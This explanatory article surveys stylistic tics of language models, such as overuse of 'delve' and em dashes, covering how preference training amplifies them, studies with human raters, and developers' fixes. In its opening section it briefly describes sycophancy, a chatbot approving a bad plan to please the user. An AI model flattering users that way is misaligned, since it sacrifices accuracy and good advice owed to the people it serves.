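# Stylistic tics of language models and when developers treat them as defects

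## What a stylistic tic is and how a developer can change one

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have habits of style that no developer asked for. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a basil plant needs a bigger pot. The answer might begin "Great question!", promise to "delve into" the needs of basil, and declare that repotting "isn't just a chore — it's an act of care". It might then use four bullet points with bold headings to say that basil needs repotting when roots grow out of the bottom of the pot. The advice is fine, but the style shows several familiar habits. The answer praises the question, uses a pet verb and an em dash, denies one thing in order to assert another, and makes a list of advice that fits in one sentence.

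A stylistic tic is a word, mark, phrase, layout or sentence pattern that appears far more often in a model's writing than in a stated reference, whatever the subject. A chatbot that often writes "suture" for surgeons doesn't have a tic, because the subject calls for the word. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a review of research and user complaints, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a tic by its purpose, as a recurring pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need".

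A tic is a quirk if it changes how an answer sounds but not what the answer tells the user or how it treats anyone. A bias is a systematic tilt in a model's judgements, advice or treatment of people. "Great question!" is a quirk if the chatbot goes on to point out a mistake in the question. If the praise comes with approval of a bad plan, it is part of a bias called sycophancy, the habit of telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Wu and colleagues ask for separate evidence on stock praise and on sycophancy, because counting phrases measures only wording, whereas finding sycophancy means comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

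A defect is any behaviour that the developer has decided to correct, even a harmless quirk. A real bias that nobody has noticed is therefore not a defect in this sense.

### Overuse compared with what

A model overuses a word or pattern when it appears more often in the model's output than in a specified reference. The reference is commonly human text of the same genre, output from the same model before later training, or output from an earlier model by the same developer. The frequency of single words is usually measured in occurrences per million words (opm).

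Sometimes it hardly matters whether a model's text is compared with a base model's or with people's. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, cut 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 in half and had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the first halves. The base model had learned only to predict text, while Meta had trained the instruction-tuned model further on example answers and on preferences between answers. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words (opm) in the base model's text to 51.4 opm in the tuned model's. In all, 814 words were significantly more frequent in the tuned model's text than in the base model's, and 813 of them were also more frequent there than in the real second halves, which people had written. Percentage increases from such low rates need some care, because 0.6 opm is only one or two occurrences in 2.3 million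 words. "Radar" made the list only because several abstracts happened to be about radar and the tuned model kept using the word.

In other cases, a model overuses a pattern compared with one reference and underuses it compared with another. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) counted the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". Human writers used it 0.94 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, while five commercial models clearly overused it, at between 2.4 and 8.7 times. Ten of twelve smaller open models used it less than 0.5 times, which is underuse compared with people. Yet in all five families to which these smaller models belong, the pattern was more frequent after training on example answers than in the base model, which would count as overuse if the base model were the reference.

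Em dashes fell to 18.4% of the study's baseline across the 13 models in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), although many readers take them as a sign of machine writing. Seven of the same models used "delve into" at more than eleven times its baseline rate. Tics also vary by genre. *Antislop* (2025) lists the words that 67 models overuse relative to human text, and "flickered" is among the top 120 for 98.5% of them, followed by words such as "muttered" and "grinned". These words are typical of fiction, and a search for them in scientific abstracts would find very little.

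An earlier model is the most convenient reference for a developer, who can compare its answers with the current model's. This comparison shows only what has changed, so it misses any habit that both models share at the same rate.

Frequency also doesn't measure whether a given use was warranted. Peng and colleagues therefore check, for each occurrence, whether anything in the context had raised the rejected idea and whether rejecting it adds information. This is slower than counting and requires an annotator with judgement, but it distinguishes correcting a real misconception from inventing one to correct.

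### Where a habit can enter

Training has several stages, and a tic can enter or grow at any of them.

In the first, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection, much of it from the web. Patterns that are common in the collection become likely in the model's output. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on "not X but Y" sentences, points to the advertising copy, motivational posts and landing pages in such collections, which often use emphatic correction. The paper calls its account of causes inferential, and it includes no measurements of a base model that could test that account.

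The next stage is training on example answers, which developers call supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to imitate a set of good responses. People wrote some of these, but other models often wrote many of them, and the model can then pick up their style. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model family Olmo 3 through its training stages. One line of models learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models and lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning at this stage. A second line, trained on examples from more sources, was 38% below the base model after the same stage. Both lines finished training at about the same low level. The range of words they used stayed steady or grew, so the result is good evidence that example answers can narrow a model's output, but only indirect evidence about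 verbal tics.

### Preference training and its two formulas

Preference training starts from comparisons. A rater, either a person or another model, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then usually fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score, its reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual assumption about how scores relate to choices, the Bradley-Terry model:

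P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because the difference stays the same.

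The comparison records which answer won but not why, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats the missing reason as a main source of error. If accurate answers in the data also tend to have tidy headings, the reward model may score headings highly regardless of accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that when every losing answer is obviously bad, the comparisons may teach preferences about format but little about subtle truthfulness.

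Training then pushes the language model towards high reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. The best possible compromise between the two has an exact form, which Rafailov and colleagues derive:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

A policy, in this vocabulary, is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible answer. The symbols mean:

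- x is the prompt, including any standing instructions, and y is one possible answer to it;
- π₀(y | x) is the starting probability, the chance that the model gave this answer before preference training;
- r(x, y) is the reward for the answer;
- β (beta) is the weight of the penalty for drifting;
- Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one;
- π\*(y | x) is the probability of the answer under the ideal policy.

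The ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward / beta). Direct preference optimisation, which the paper introduced, trains toward the same policy using the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

A large beta penalizes drift heavily, so the model stays close to where it started. With a small beta, even slight differences in reward become large differences in probability, and if a single answer has the highest reward, it gets nearly all the probability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines rewards that only mark answers right or wrong. With such rewards, the ideal policy would keep every right answer in its original proportion. A real model can seldom match that ideal, and as beta shrinks it tends to settle on a few right answers.

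Juzek and Ward showed raters pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one of which used more of the words that the tuned Llama overuses. The raters chose that version 52.4% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1 under the Bradley-Terry formula. For two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, so training multiplies the odds between them by exp(reward difference / beta). At a beta of 1, the odds of the version with more overused words grow by a factor of 1.1. At 0.1 the factor is 2.6, and at 0.02 it is about 120. The betas are arbitrary, and the calculation assumes that training reaches the ideal policy, which it does not. Still, training could plausibly turn a preference too slight for raters to notice into an obvious habit.

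The formula also multiplies by the starting probability, so preference training mostly amplifies what the model already does now and then, and a phrase with almost no starting probability needs a very large reward to appear. Human raters' preferences may strengthen this effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, reports that raters systematically prefer familiar, typical text. If the reward therefore contains a term α · log π₀(y | x), where α measures the strength of that preference, the formula raises the starting probability to the power 1 + α/β, and answers that were already likely gain at the expense of the rest. This effect is stronger when β is small.

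### When a model's outputs become training data

Developers also reuse a model's own answers as training examples, which can reinforce a tic. *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI's account of the creature metaphors in its GPT-5 models, describes how this happens. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word. The model then uses that word more often in the answers it generates during training. Some of those answers go into the next set of examples, and the model learns the word again by imitation. In the formula's terms, the earlier π\* has become part of the new π₀, and removing the original reward does not undo that.

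### Five ways to correct a tic

A developer can intervene at several levels, and the formula shows what each intervention changes. The first option is for users to set custom instructions, such as "no bullet points", that apply to all of their own conversations. These instructions change x, the text the model reads before it answers, and take effect from the next conversation. They don't change the model's weights, the numbers that training set, or the answers other users get.

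The system prompt does the same for all users of a product. It holds the developer's standing instructions, and the developer can change it in an afternoon. OpenAI used such an instruction against the goblins in Codex, its coding tool, and published a command that let users remove it. The habit was still in the model's weights. Bans in a prompt have two further weaknesses. Wu and colleagues warn that a list of forbidden words can change the wording without changing the model's judgements, and Peng and colleagues point out that suppressing a sentence pattern also removes its proper uses. Some evidence suggests that changes made when the model answers cannot restore variety lost in training. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped some Olmo 3 models from reasoning before they answered, the lost variety did not return. They did not test style instructions, which may work better against a single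 word than against a general lack of variety.

A developer can also filter the training data by removing some or all of the examples that contain the tic. This changes π₀ for the next model, and also changes the reward if the filter covers preference data, but it doesn't affect a model already in service. Filtering out a rare noun is easier than filtering out a sentence pattern with many legitimate uses. If the reward still favours the tic, preference training can bring it back.

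If a tic comes from the reward, the developer can drop the faulty reward signal or repair the reward model. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) repairs a reward model by estimating how each pair of answers in its training data affects its reliance on surface cues, giving every pair a new weight, and training the reward model again. But users see a change only after a language model has been trained with the repaired reward model, and that language model still starts this training with any habits it learned from web text or example answers.

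Retraining is the slowest and most expensive way to change a tic, and the only one that replaces the weights. The developer can restart from the base model or a later stage. Anything the model learned before that point stays, and so does any unidentified cause in the data or reward. Training can also start too early. OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause of the goblin tic, so it had to rely on an instruction instead.

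Developers have had much the same ways to change every tic, yet some tics faded and others stayed. The difference could depend on how easily a developer can detect the habit, how deeply ingrained it is, or whether raters like it. It is also unclear whether annoyance is a good reason to correct a tic, since users complain about harmless words and may enjoy harmful flattery. Juzek and Ward raise the further problem of whose annoyance should count, since the raters who reward a word are usually not the readers who are tired of it.

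## "Delve" and the vocabulary of ChatGPT

"Delve" became notorious within about two weeks in the spring of 2024. Jeremy Nguyen posted about the changing vocabulary of scientific papers on 30 March, Philip Shapira published a note titled "Delving into 'delve'" the next day, and Patrick Koppenburg posted on 1 April. *Delving Into PubMed Records*, a study of medical vocabulary, reports that early studies on detecting machine-written text had picked out similar words, including "commendable", "meticulous", "intricate" and "realm". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) cites an 8 April post by the ChatGPT account on X as OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models overuse certain words.

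These sightings could have been misleading. Words spread through science for ordinary reasons, and anyone who has heard that "delve" is suspicious will start to notice it. Researchers had to show that the rise was real and that it came from ChatGPT before they could ask why ChatGPT used the word so often.

### Measuring the rise

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) adapts the method epidemiologists use to estimate excess deaths, in which they compare the deaths in a crisis with the number expected from earlier years. The paper applies the same comparison to words in 15.1 million English abstracts published from 2010 to 2024 and indexed in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers.

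"Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary" compares the actual and expected use of 26,657 words in 2024 abstracts. For each word, p is the share of abstracts that contained it, and q is the expected share, found by extending a line through the word's 2021 and 2022 shares to 2024. The paper leaves out 2023 because ChatGPT might already have affected that year's abstracts. The ratio p/q works best for detecting increases in rare words, and the gap p − q works best for common ones. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, "underscores" in 13.8 times as many and "showcasing" in 10.7 times as many. Among common words, "potential" had the largest gap the paper reports, at 5.2 percentage points.

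The word "zika" reached 40 times its expected share in 2017, so a 28-fold excess has precedent. The excess words of 2024 were unusual in their number and kind. In 2021, at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, 190 words passed the study's threshold for excess use, and almost all of the pandemic's excess words concerned subject matter, such as "remdesivir". In 2024, 454 words passed the threshold, of which 379 were words of style, mostly verbs. No event in biology in 2023 explains the rise of "delves" in the way the pandemic explains the rise of "remdesivir".

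The gap also gives an estimate of how many authors used a language model. If 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected contain "potential", and language models are the only cause, then models processed at least 5.2% of all abstracts. Kobak and colleagues raised this lower bound by counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a list. A list of 291 rarer style words gave 13.6%, and a separate list of ten common ones, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4%. Their published estimate is the average, 13.5%. The February 2025 version of the preprint, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024), covered 14 million abstracts and gave a lower bound of 10%, which is why both figures circulate.

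The bound would be too high if people had begun to use the words on their own. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, describes research on about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks in which the use of "delve" and "meticulous" rose abruptly after ChatGPT appeared. Some speakers may have been reading scripts written with a model's help, but a second analysis cited in the review found the same trend in unscripted podcast speech. Kobak and colleagues accept that their method can't tell whether a model generated a word or a person picked it up from one, though they expect the second effect to be much smaller and slower.

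The rise extends beyond biomedical abstracts. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2025) tracked twelve words across six databases and compared them with plainer alternatives. In Scopus, a general index of research, the share of papers with a form of "delve" in the title, abstract or keywords rose from 0.07% in 2022 to 1.05% in 2024, while "investigate" rose only from 17.83% to 19.41%. Kousha and Thelwall selected five of the twelve words partly because their use jumped in 2024, so the growth of those five is weak evidence, but they took "delve" and "underscore" from earlier research.

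They also searched the full text of 2.4 million open-access papers. Of the 2024 papers that used "delve", 59.3% also used "underscore", up from 7.5% in 2022. "Underscore" had also become more common across all the open-access papers in the database, but only to about 20%. If each word had become fashionable independently, there would be no particular reason for them to appear together in the same papers.

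### Tracing the words to ChatGPT

A sudden rise after ChatGPT's release is circumstantial evidence. Juzek and Ward added a direct comparison with ChatGPT's own writing, in three steps.

They compared each word's frequency in 2020 with its frequency in the first months of 2024, using 26.7 million PubMed abstracts that contained 5.2 billion words. About 7,300 words had become significantly more frequent. Starting from the largest increases, the two authors independently removed words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 words without one.

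Next, they took 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and had GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, summarize each one and write a new abstract from the summary. This gave them 9,953 machine-written abstracts to compare with the human originals. They then kept only those of the 50 rising words that GPT-3.5 also used significantly more than people did, which left 21 "focal words". This removed "mash", for example, which had become ten times as frequent for no clear reason but which ChatGPT isn't known to overuse.

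The table gives some of them in occurrences per million words. Its last column comes from a later test, in which Juzek and Ward gave the same summaries to GPT-4o-mini.

| Word | PubMed 2020 | PubMed 2024 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.21 | 14.38 | 183.17 | 23.01 |
| delve | 0.58 | 8.50 | 19.46 | 18.17 |
| intricate | 6.22 | 44.22 | 163.04 | 316.14 |
| underscores | 4.50 | 45.19 | 60.39 | 1,048.94 |
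| underscore | 7.42 | 36.40 | 18.12 | 1,365.08 |
| boasts | 0.11 | 1.15 | 5.37 | 0.61 |

"Delves" became 68 times as frequent in four years. The abstracts average about 195 words, so the word went from appearing in roughly one abstract in 24,000 to one in 360. Kobak and colleagues' figure of 28 is lower because they compared 2024 with a projected trend and counted abstracts containing the word rather than every occurrence. Almost all 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the model seems to have accelerated existing trends.

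### Training data, dialect and architecture

The model might use "delves" hundreds of times as often as biomedical authors did because it learned from text in which the word is common. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-3.5's training data, so Juzek and Ward checked collections that probably resemble parts of it. "Delves" appeared 3.20 times per million words in physics, mathematics and computing abstracts on arXiv, 0.79 times in a collection of mostly news, and 0.53 times in Wikipedia, all far below the model's 183. The model could still have seen some other kind of text that uses "delves" often, but nobody has identified it.

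Another conjecture is that the people who rate answers for AI companies rewarded wording that seemed normal to them. Many work in African countries where English is widely used, and Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* in April 2024 that words like "delve" might be more common in English there, particularly in Nigeria. Juzek and Ward looked for the focal words in the International Corpus of English, which samples the language country by country, and found no variety that used them unusually often.

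This check does not support the conjecture, but it is only weak evidence against it. Most of the national samples contain about a million words. At its 2020 PubMed rate, "delve" would appear less than once on average in a sample that size, and a variety of English that used it five times as often would yield only about three examples. Raters might also reward a word they seldom use themselves, because it seems formal or educated.

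Evidence from other languages makes it less likely that a dialect of English is the whole explanation. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had GPT-4.1-mini complete sentences from news articles and compared the results with the real endings. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused content words in 24 of the 34 languages. A dialect of English can't directly explain the overuse of "podkreślać" in Polish, but it might do so indirectly. Juzek suggests that preferences learned mainly from English feedback could spread to related words in other languages.

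A third possible explanation is the model's design. Its architecture, or the way it divides text into units, might favour certain words. Juzek and Ward tested this with the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, which share an architecture. They ran both versions over the human and GPT-3.5 abstracts and calculated entropy per word, a measure of the model's uncertainty. They interpret higher entropy to mean that the text was less predictable to the model. They later repeated the test on two newer Llama models.

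| Model | Human abstracts | GPT-3.5 abstracts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 1.616 | 1.633 | +0.017 |
| Llama 2 chat | 1.051 | 0.886 | −0.165 |
| Llama 3 base | 1.862 | 1.928 | +0.066 |
| Llama 3 chat | 1.174 | 1.165 | −0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 1.854 | 1.838 | −0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 chat | 1.731 | 1.653 | −0.078 |

Entropy fell for both kinds of text after the extra training, but it fell further for GPT-3.5's text in all three model families. The architecture didn't change, so the chat models' greater familiarity with ChatGPT's style must come mainly from the extra training.

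The test can't show that "delve" and similar words caused the difference, because machine-written abstracts also differ from human ones in sentence structure, rhythm and organization. It also used Llama, not ChatGPT, and Llama's chat versions had gone through both training on example answers and preference training, so the test can't separate the effects of these two stages. Juzek and Ward still suspect that training data and model design have some influence, despite finding no evidence of it.

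Juzek and Ward's second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, counted words directly in text from the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2. Of 32 words that earlier research had linked to language models, 28 were more frequent in the tuned version's text. Juzek and Ward attribute this to preference training because no other difference between the versions is known to cause overuse. This reasoning does not rule out example answers as a cause, especially if another model wrote them.

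### Two experiments with raters

If preference training is responsible, raters should prefer texts that contain the favoured words. Juzek and Ward tested this twice.

For their first experiment, Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Participants saw pairs of short abstracts that GPT-3.5 had written about the same paper and chose the one they preferred. In 30 critical pairs, one abstract had to contain at least three focal words and the other none. Another 30 pairs, with no focal words in either abstract, served as a baseline. Each person rated five critical pairs and ten baseline pairs, along with items that tested attention and command of English. Removing careless and hurried responses left 1,822 ratings, 607 of them on critical pairs.

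Juzek and Ward had expected participants to prefer the abstracts with the focal words. Participants instead slightly preferred the abstracts without them, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). While preparing the pairs, Juzek and Ward had noticed that GPT-3.5 kept putting "delve" in the first sentence, as in "This study delves into", and half of the critical pairs opened this way. On these pairs, participants chose the version without focal words about 58% of the time, a significant difference from the baseline (p = 0.023). On the other pairs, they chose the version with focal words about 52% of the time, which was not significant.

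Juzek and Ward suspect that participants had already learned to associate "delve" with ChatGPT. The split analysis was exploratory, though, and a simpler explanation, based on the texts, is that forcing a model to use particular words can make it write badly. One of the "delve" abstracts claims that its findings "surpass previous knowledge" about blood pressure and spinal injury, which a reader might well reject even with no opinion of "delve".

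The second experiment avoided forced wording. Juzek and Ward had the tuned Llama 3.2 write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. They discarded versions shorter than 90 or longer than 110 words and any that contained one of the 21 focal words, which left 8,710. They scored each version by adding up how much more often the tuned Llama used each word in it than the base model did, then built 30 pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring versions of the same abstract. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7, and their average lengths were almost identical.

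The 400 participants came from the Global South, the poorer regions where AI companies often hire raters. Nine in ten were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Each was asked to rate 20 of the 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward kept 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings, and participants chose the high-scoring version in 52.4% of them. They chose it 54.5% of the time when it didn't contain "nuanced", the word with the steepest rise in Llama's vocabulary, but only 46.6% of the time when it did. From these percentages, about eight of the pairs appear to have involved "nuanced".

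The evidence for an overall preference is weaker than the main test suggests. That test gives a probability below 1% of seeing such a result by chance, but it treats every rating as independent, even though each participant rated many pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It estimates the preference at 0.524, with a z-score of 33.2, but that score measures the distance from zero, and chance here is 0.5. With the same standard error, the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance, a result that would arise by luck roughly one time in eight. A real preference remains plausible, particularly for pairs without "nuanced".

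Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants, or 46.8%. Eleven had completed too few items, 158 had failed an attention check that told them to click a particular button, and 18 had answered too fast. Juzek and Ward cite other online studies with similar rates, and removing people who click without reading reduces noise. But professional raters are often hurried too, and Juzek and Ward suggest that they may judge quality by impressive words because this is quicker than following the argument. If so, the exclusions may have removed people who behave much like real raters. If hurried raters simply click at random, the effect would be weaker in practice than in the experiment.

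Other features of the tuned model's style, such as "not X but Y" sentences, could also have influenced the raters' choices, since they may appear in the versions with many favoured words. Juzek and Ward inspected the pairs and found no clear pattern, but they couldn't rule this out. The second experiment also provides no evidence that raters like "delve", because they had removed it and the other 20 focal words from every text. In the only experiment that tested "delve", raters disliked it.

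### From a slight preference to a habit

In the formulas for preference training, a 52.4% to 47.6% split corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. As long as the preferred version is rare, ideal training multiplies its frequency by nearly exp(0.096/β), where β is the penalty weight. At a β of 0.1, the factor is about 2.6, so a style found in 1% of answers would reach 2.6%. At 0.05, the factor is about 6.8 and the style would reach 6.5%. At 0.02, the factor is about 122 and the style would reach 55%.

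These values of β are assumptions, and the reward difference was measured between whole texts that differ in several words. If five words contributed equally, each would account for a difference of about 0.019, which would multiply a word's frequency by only 1.2 at a β of 0.1 and by 2.6 at 0.02. The tuned Llama used the verb "underscore" 29 times as often as the base model did. A fifth of the measured preference could produce that increase only if β were below 0.006. Either training amplified preferences very strongly, or Llama's raters liked the word more than these participants did, or something else also raised its frequency.

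"Nuanced" fits the calculation worst. Its choice rate of 46.6% implies a negative reward difference, which at a β of 0.1 would cut the frequency of texts containing the word to about a quarter. Yet the tuned Llama used it more than 80 times as often as the base model. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word had begun to stand out, as "delve" had. If they are right, opinions had changed between the raters' work and the experiment, and no experiment with present-day participants can fully show what the original raters preferred.

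### The raters and the readers

Juzek and Ward report that raters tend to be young and to live in the Global South, while most criticism of "delve", and most research on it, has come from the Global North. A model can therefore match its raters' preferences closely and still irritate many of its users.

It isn't clear which difference between the groups matters. Dialect could be the cause, although the corpus check did not support this. Age is another possibility, because younger people often lead changes in language and most of the favoured words were already spreading. Or the task itself might be responsible, if anyone comparing unfamiliar texts quickly would rely on the same words as signs of quality. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because neither included a comparison group of older participants or participants from the Global North.

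### Why "delve" declined

"Delve" began to decline in new papers almost as soon as it became notorious. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) counted words in 1.29 million arXiv abstracts from 2018 to 2024. Authors post papers there before journals publish them, so changes in wording show up quickly. Use of "delve" peaked in the first three months of 2024. From April, it became less frequent, as did "intricate" and several other words that researchers had just linked to ChatGPT. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising.

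One explanation is that authors kept using ChatGPT but removed the embarrassing words or told it to avoid them. Geng and Trotta favour this account because of the timing. Another research group had attributed the fall to GPT-4o, but OpenAI released that model in May 2024, a month after the fall began. The continued rise of "significant" also fits, since few readers would take such an ordinary word as a sign of machine writing. Telling ChatGPT to avoid the words may not have been enough, though. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini not to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing" while revising abstracts, the words became less frequent but didn't disappear.

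The models were changing as well. In Juzek and Ward's test, GPT-3.5 used the four forms of "delve" a total of 218 times per million words, and GPT-4o-mini used them only 42 times. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024, after the decline had started, but the model could have helped sustain it. Juzek and Ward mention as possible reasons for the difference that OpenAI intervened deliberately, that raters reacted against the word, or that their own method affected the result, since GPT-4o-mini worked from summaries written by GPT-3.5. If raters were the reason, people who had learned to distrust "delve" would have trained the next model to avoid it.

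*Beyond Via* (Geng, Dong and Poibeau, 2026) reports that newer models have abandoned "delve" and "intricate", though it plots the trend without giving counts. It tested eleven models on revising 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the last three all released in the second half of 2025. The task may partly explain the result, because a model revising a finished abstract has less opportunity to introduce a word it overuses than one writing freely. When GPT-4o-mini wrote whole abstracts for Juzek and Ward, it still used "delve" 42 times per million words, about 41 times the rate in PubMed abstracts from 2020.

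Authors had less reason to avoid "furthermore". Geng and colleagues found that every model they tested except GPT-5 nano strongly favoured it. Its frequency in real arXiv abstracts rose sharply but has recently fallen back close to its earlier trend. The decline could mean that authors have moved to models like GPT-5 nano, though some may also have grown tired of the word.

The decline of one word is weak evidence that models have stopped overusing words. GPT-4o-mini used "delve" less, but its rate for "underscore", "underscores" and "underscoring" was 2,728 occurrences per million, about 31 times GPT-3.5's rate of 89. Authors seem to have left many of these in their papers. Kousha and Thelwall found a form of "underscore" in about 3% of full-text papers from 2022 and in nearly 30% of those from the first seven months of 2025. They suggest that it sounds more natural in a scientific paper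 than "delve" does.

Juzek's comparison of models suggests the same stability. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI released years apart, had very similar rankings of overused words in English news text, with a correlation of 0.92. "Emphasize" ranked near the top for GPT-4.1-mini, appearing near the start of 5,180 out of 100,000 completions, compared with 16 of the human ones. The correlation with Google's Gemini was much lower, at 0.46, so models from different developers overuse only some of the same words.

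Newer models have their own favourite words in other kinds of writing. Geng and colleagues found that DeepSeek and GPT-5 models tend to favour "via" and "beyond" in titles for scientific papers, and both words became unusually frequent in real titles in 2025. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found "quiet" in 66% of the poems by GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%.

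## Em dashes

The em dash (—) is a horizontal stroke about as wide as a capital M. It can replace a comma, a colon or a pair of parentheses, and English writers have used it for centuries. In 2025, many readers began to take it as a sign that a chatbot had written the text. Some people on social media called it the "ChatGPT hyphen", according to *The Em Dash*, an episode of the design podcast 99% Invisible. *The dash for AI* (2025), a post on the punctuation blog Shady Characters, lists complaints from LinkedIn, Reddit, Instagram and OpenAI's own forum.

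Em dashes may have stood out because of what people usually read. An article from McGill University points out that models learn from essays and articles, where em dashes are fairly common, while many people mostly read texts and emails and had rarely seen one before. Em dashes would then look odd to them even if models used them no more often than essayists do.

Users also complained that ChatGPT kept using em dashes after they had told it to stop. In the thread on OpenAI's forum, they posted many prompts that hadn't worked.

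### OpenAI's partial fix

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed ChatGPT's em dashes with the comedian Theo Von in an interview that Fortune (2025) covered in July. According to 99% Invisible's transcript, Von asked why ChatGPT has "that hyphen thing". Altman answered that many users liked em dashes, "so we added more em dashes", and that there were now too many. He called the result annoying and said OpenAI should fix it.

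In November 2025, Altman wrote on X that if users told ChatGPT in their custom instructions not to use em dashes, "it finally does what it's supposed to do!" He called this a "small-but-happy win." Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* pointed out that this didn't change how often ChatGPT used the mark by default. OpenAI confirmed on Threads that the improvement depended on an explicit custom instruction, according to heise's *Sam Altman*, a German news report. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* warned that a request typed into the chat might still fail. Even the custom instruction didn't work for everyone, and some users replied to Altman with screenshots of new em dashes.

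The change followed the release of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI promoted as better at following instructions. Gizmodo took the user-by-user fix as a sign that OpenAI didn't know what caused the habit. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's remark in July that OpenAI had added the dashes because users liked them. But the remark was casual, and he didn't explain how OpenAI had added them or why it couldn't just remove them.

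### Counting dashes in twelve models

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays by twelve models from five companies. Each model wrote about 1,000 words on each of ten everyday topics under each of two prompts, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote on only three topics. The plain prompt asked only for the essay. The prose-only prompt also asked for flowing paragraphs and banned markdown, the plain-text symbols that chat programs display as headings, bold type and bullet points. Freeburg used the companies' programming interfaces without a system prompt, so people using the ChatGPT app may have seen different rates.

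The table gives the results per 1,000 words. The last column counts headings, bullet points, numbered lists and bold text.

| Model | Em dashes, plain prompt | Em dashes, prose-only prompt | Markdown features, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 | 6.15 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 | 5.36 |
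| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.16 | 4.23 | 6.03 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | 5.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The prose-only prompt removed all markdown from the output of every model except Claude Haiku 3.5, which kept a little. The prompt's effect on em dashes varied much more. Five of the ten models that used em dashes dropped about 80% or more of them, even though the prompt never mentioned them. The other five kept most of theirs. Two of those five used slightly more, which Freeburg attributes to chance.

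For comparison, Freeburg counted the em dashes in eight published essays by people, totaling 57,232 words. The average was 3.23 per 1,000 words, and the essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1 used more than three times the human average, but fewer than the most dash-heavy essay. Four of the models used fewer than the human average. Em dash overuse is thus a tic of only some models, which may help explain why *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* found em dash use far below its baseline in a different set of models. Eight essays are too few to establish a norm, especially as they were literary criticism, journalism and technical writing, while the models wrote about everyday topics.

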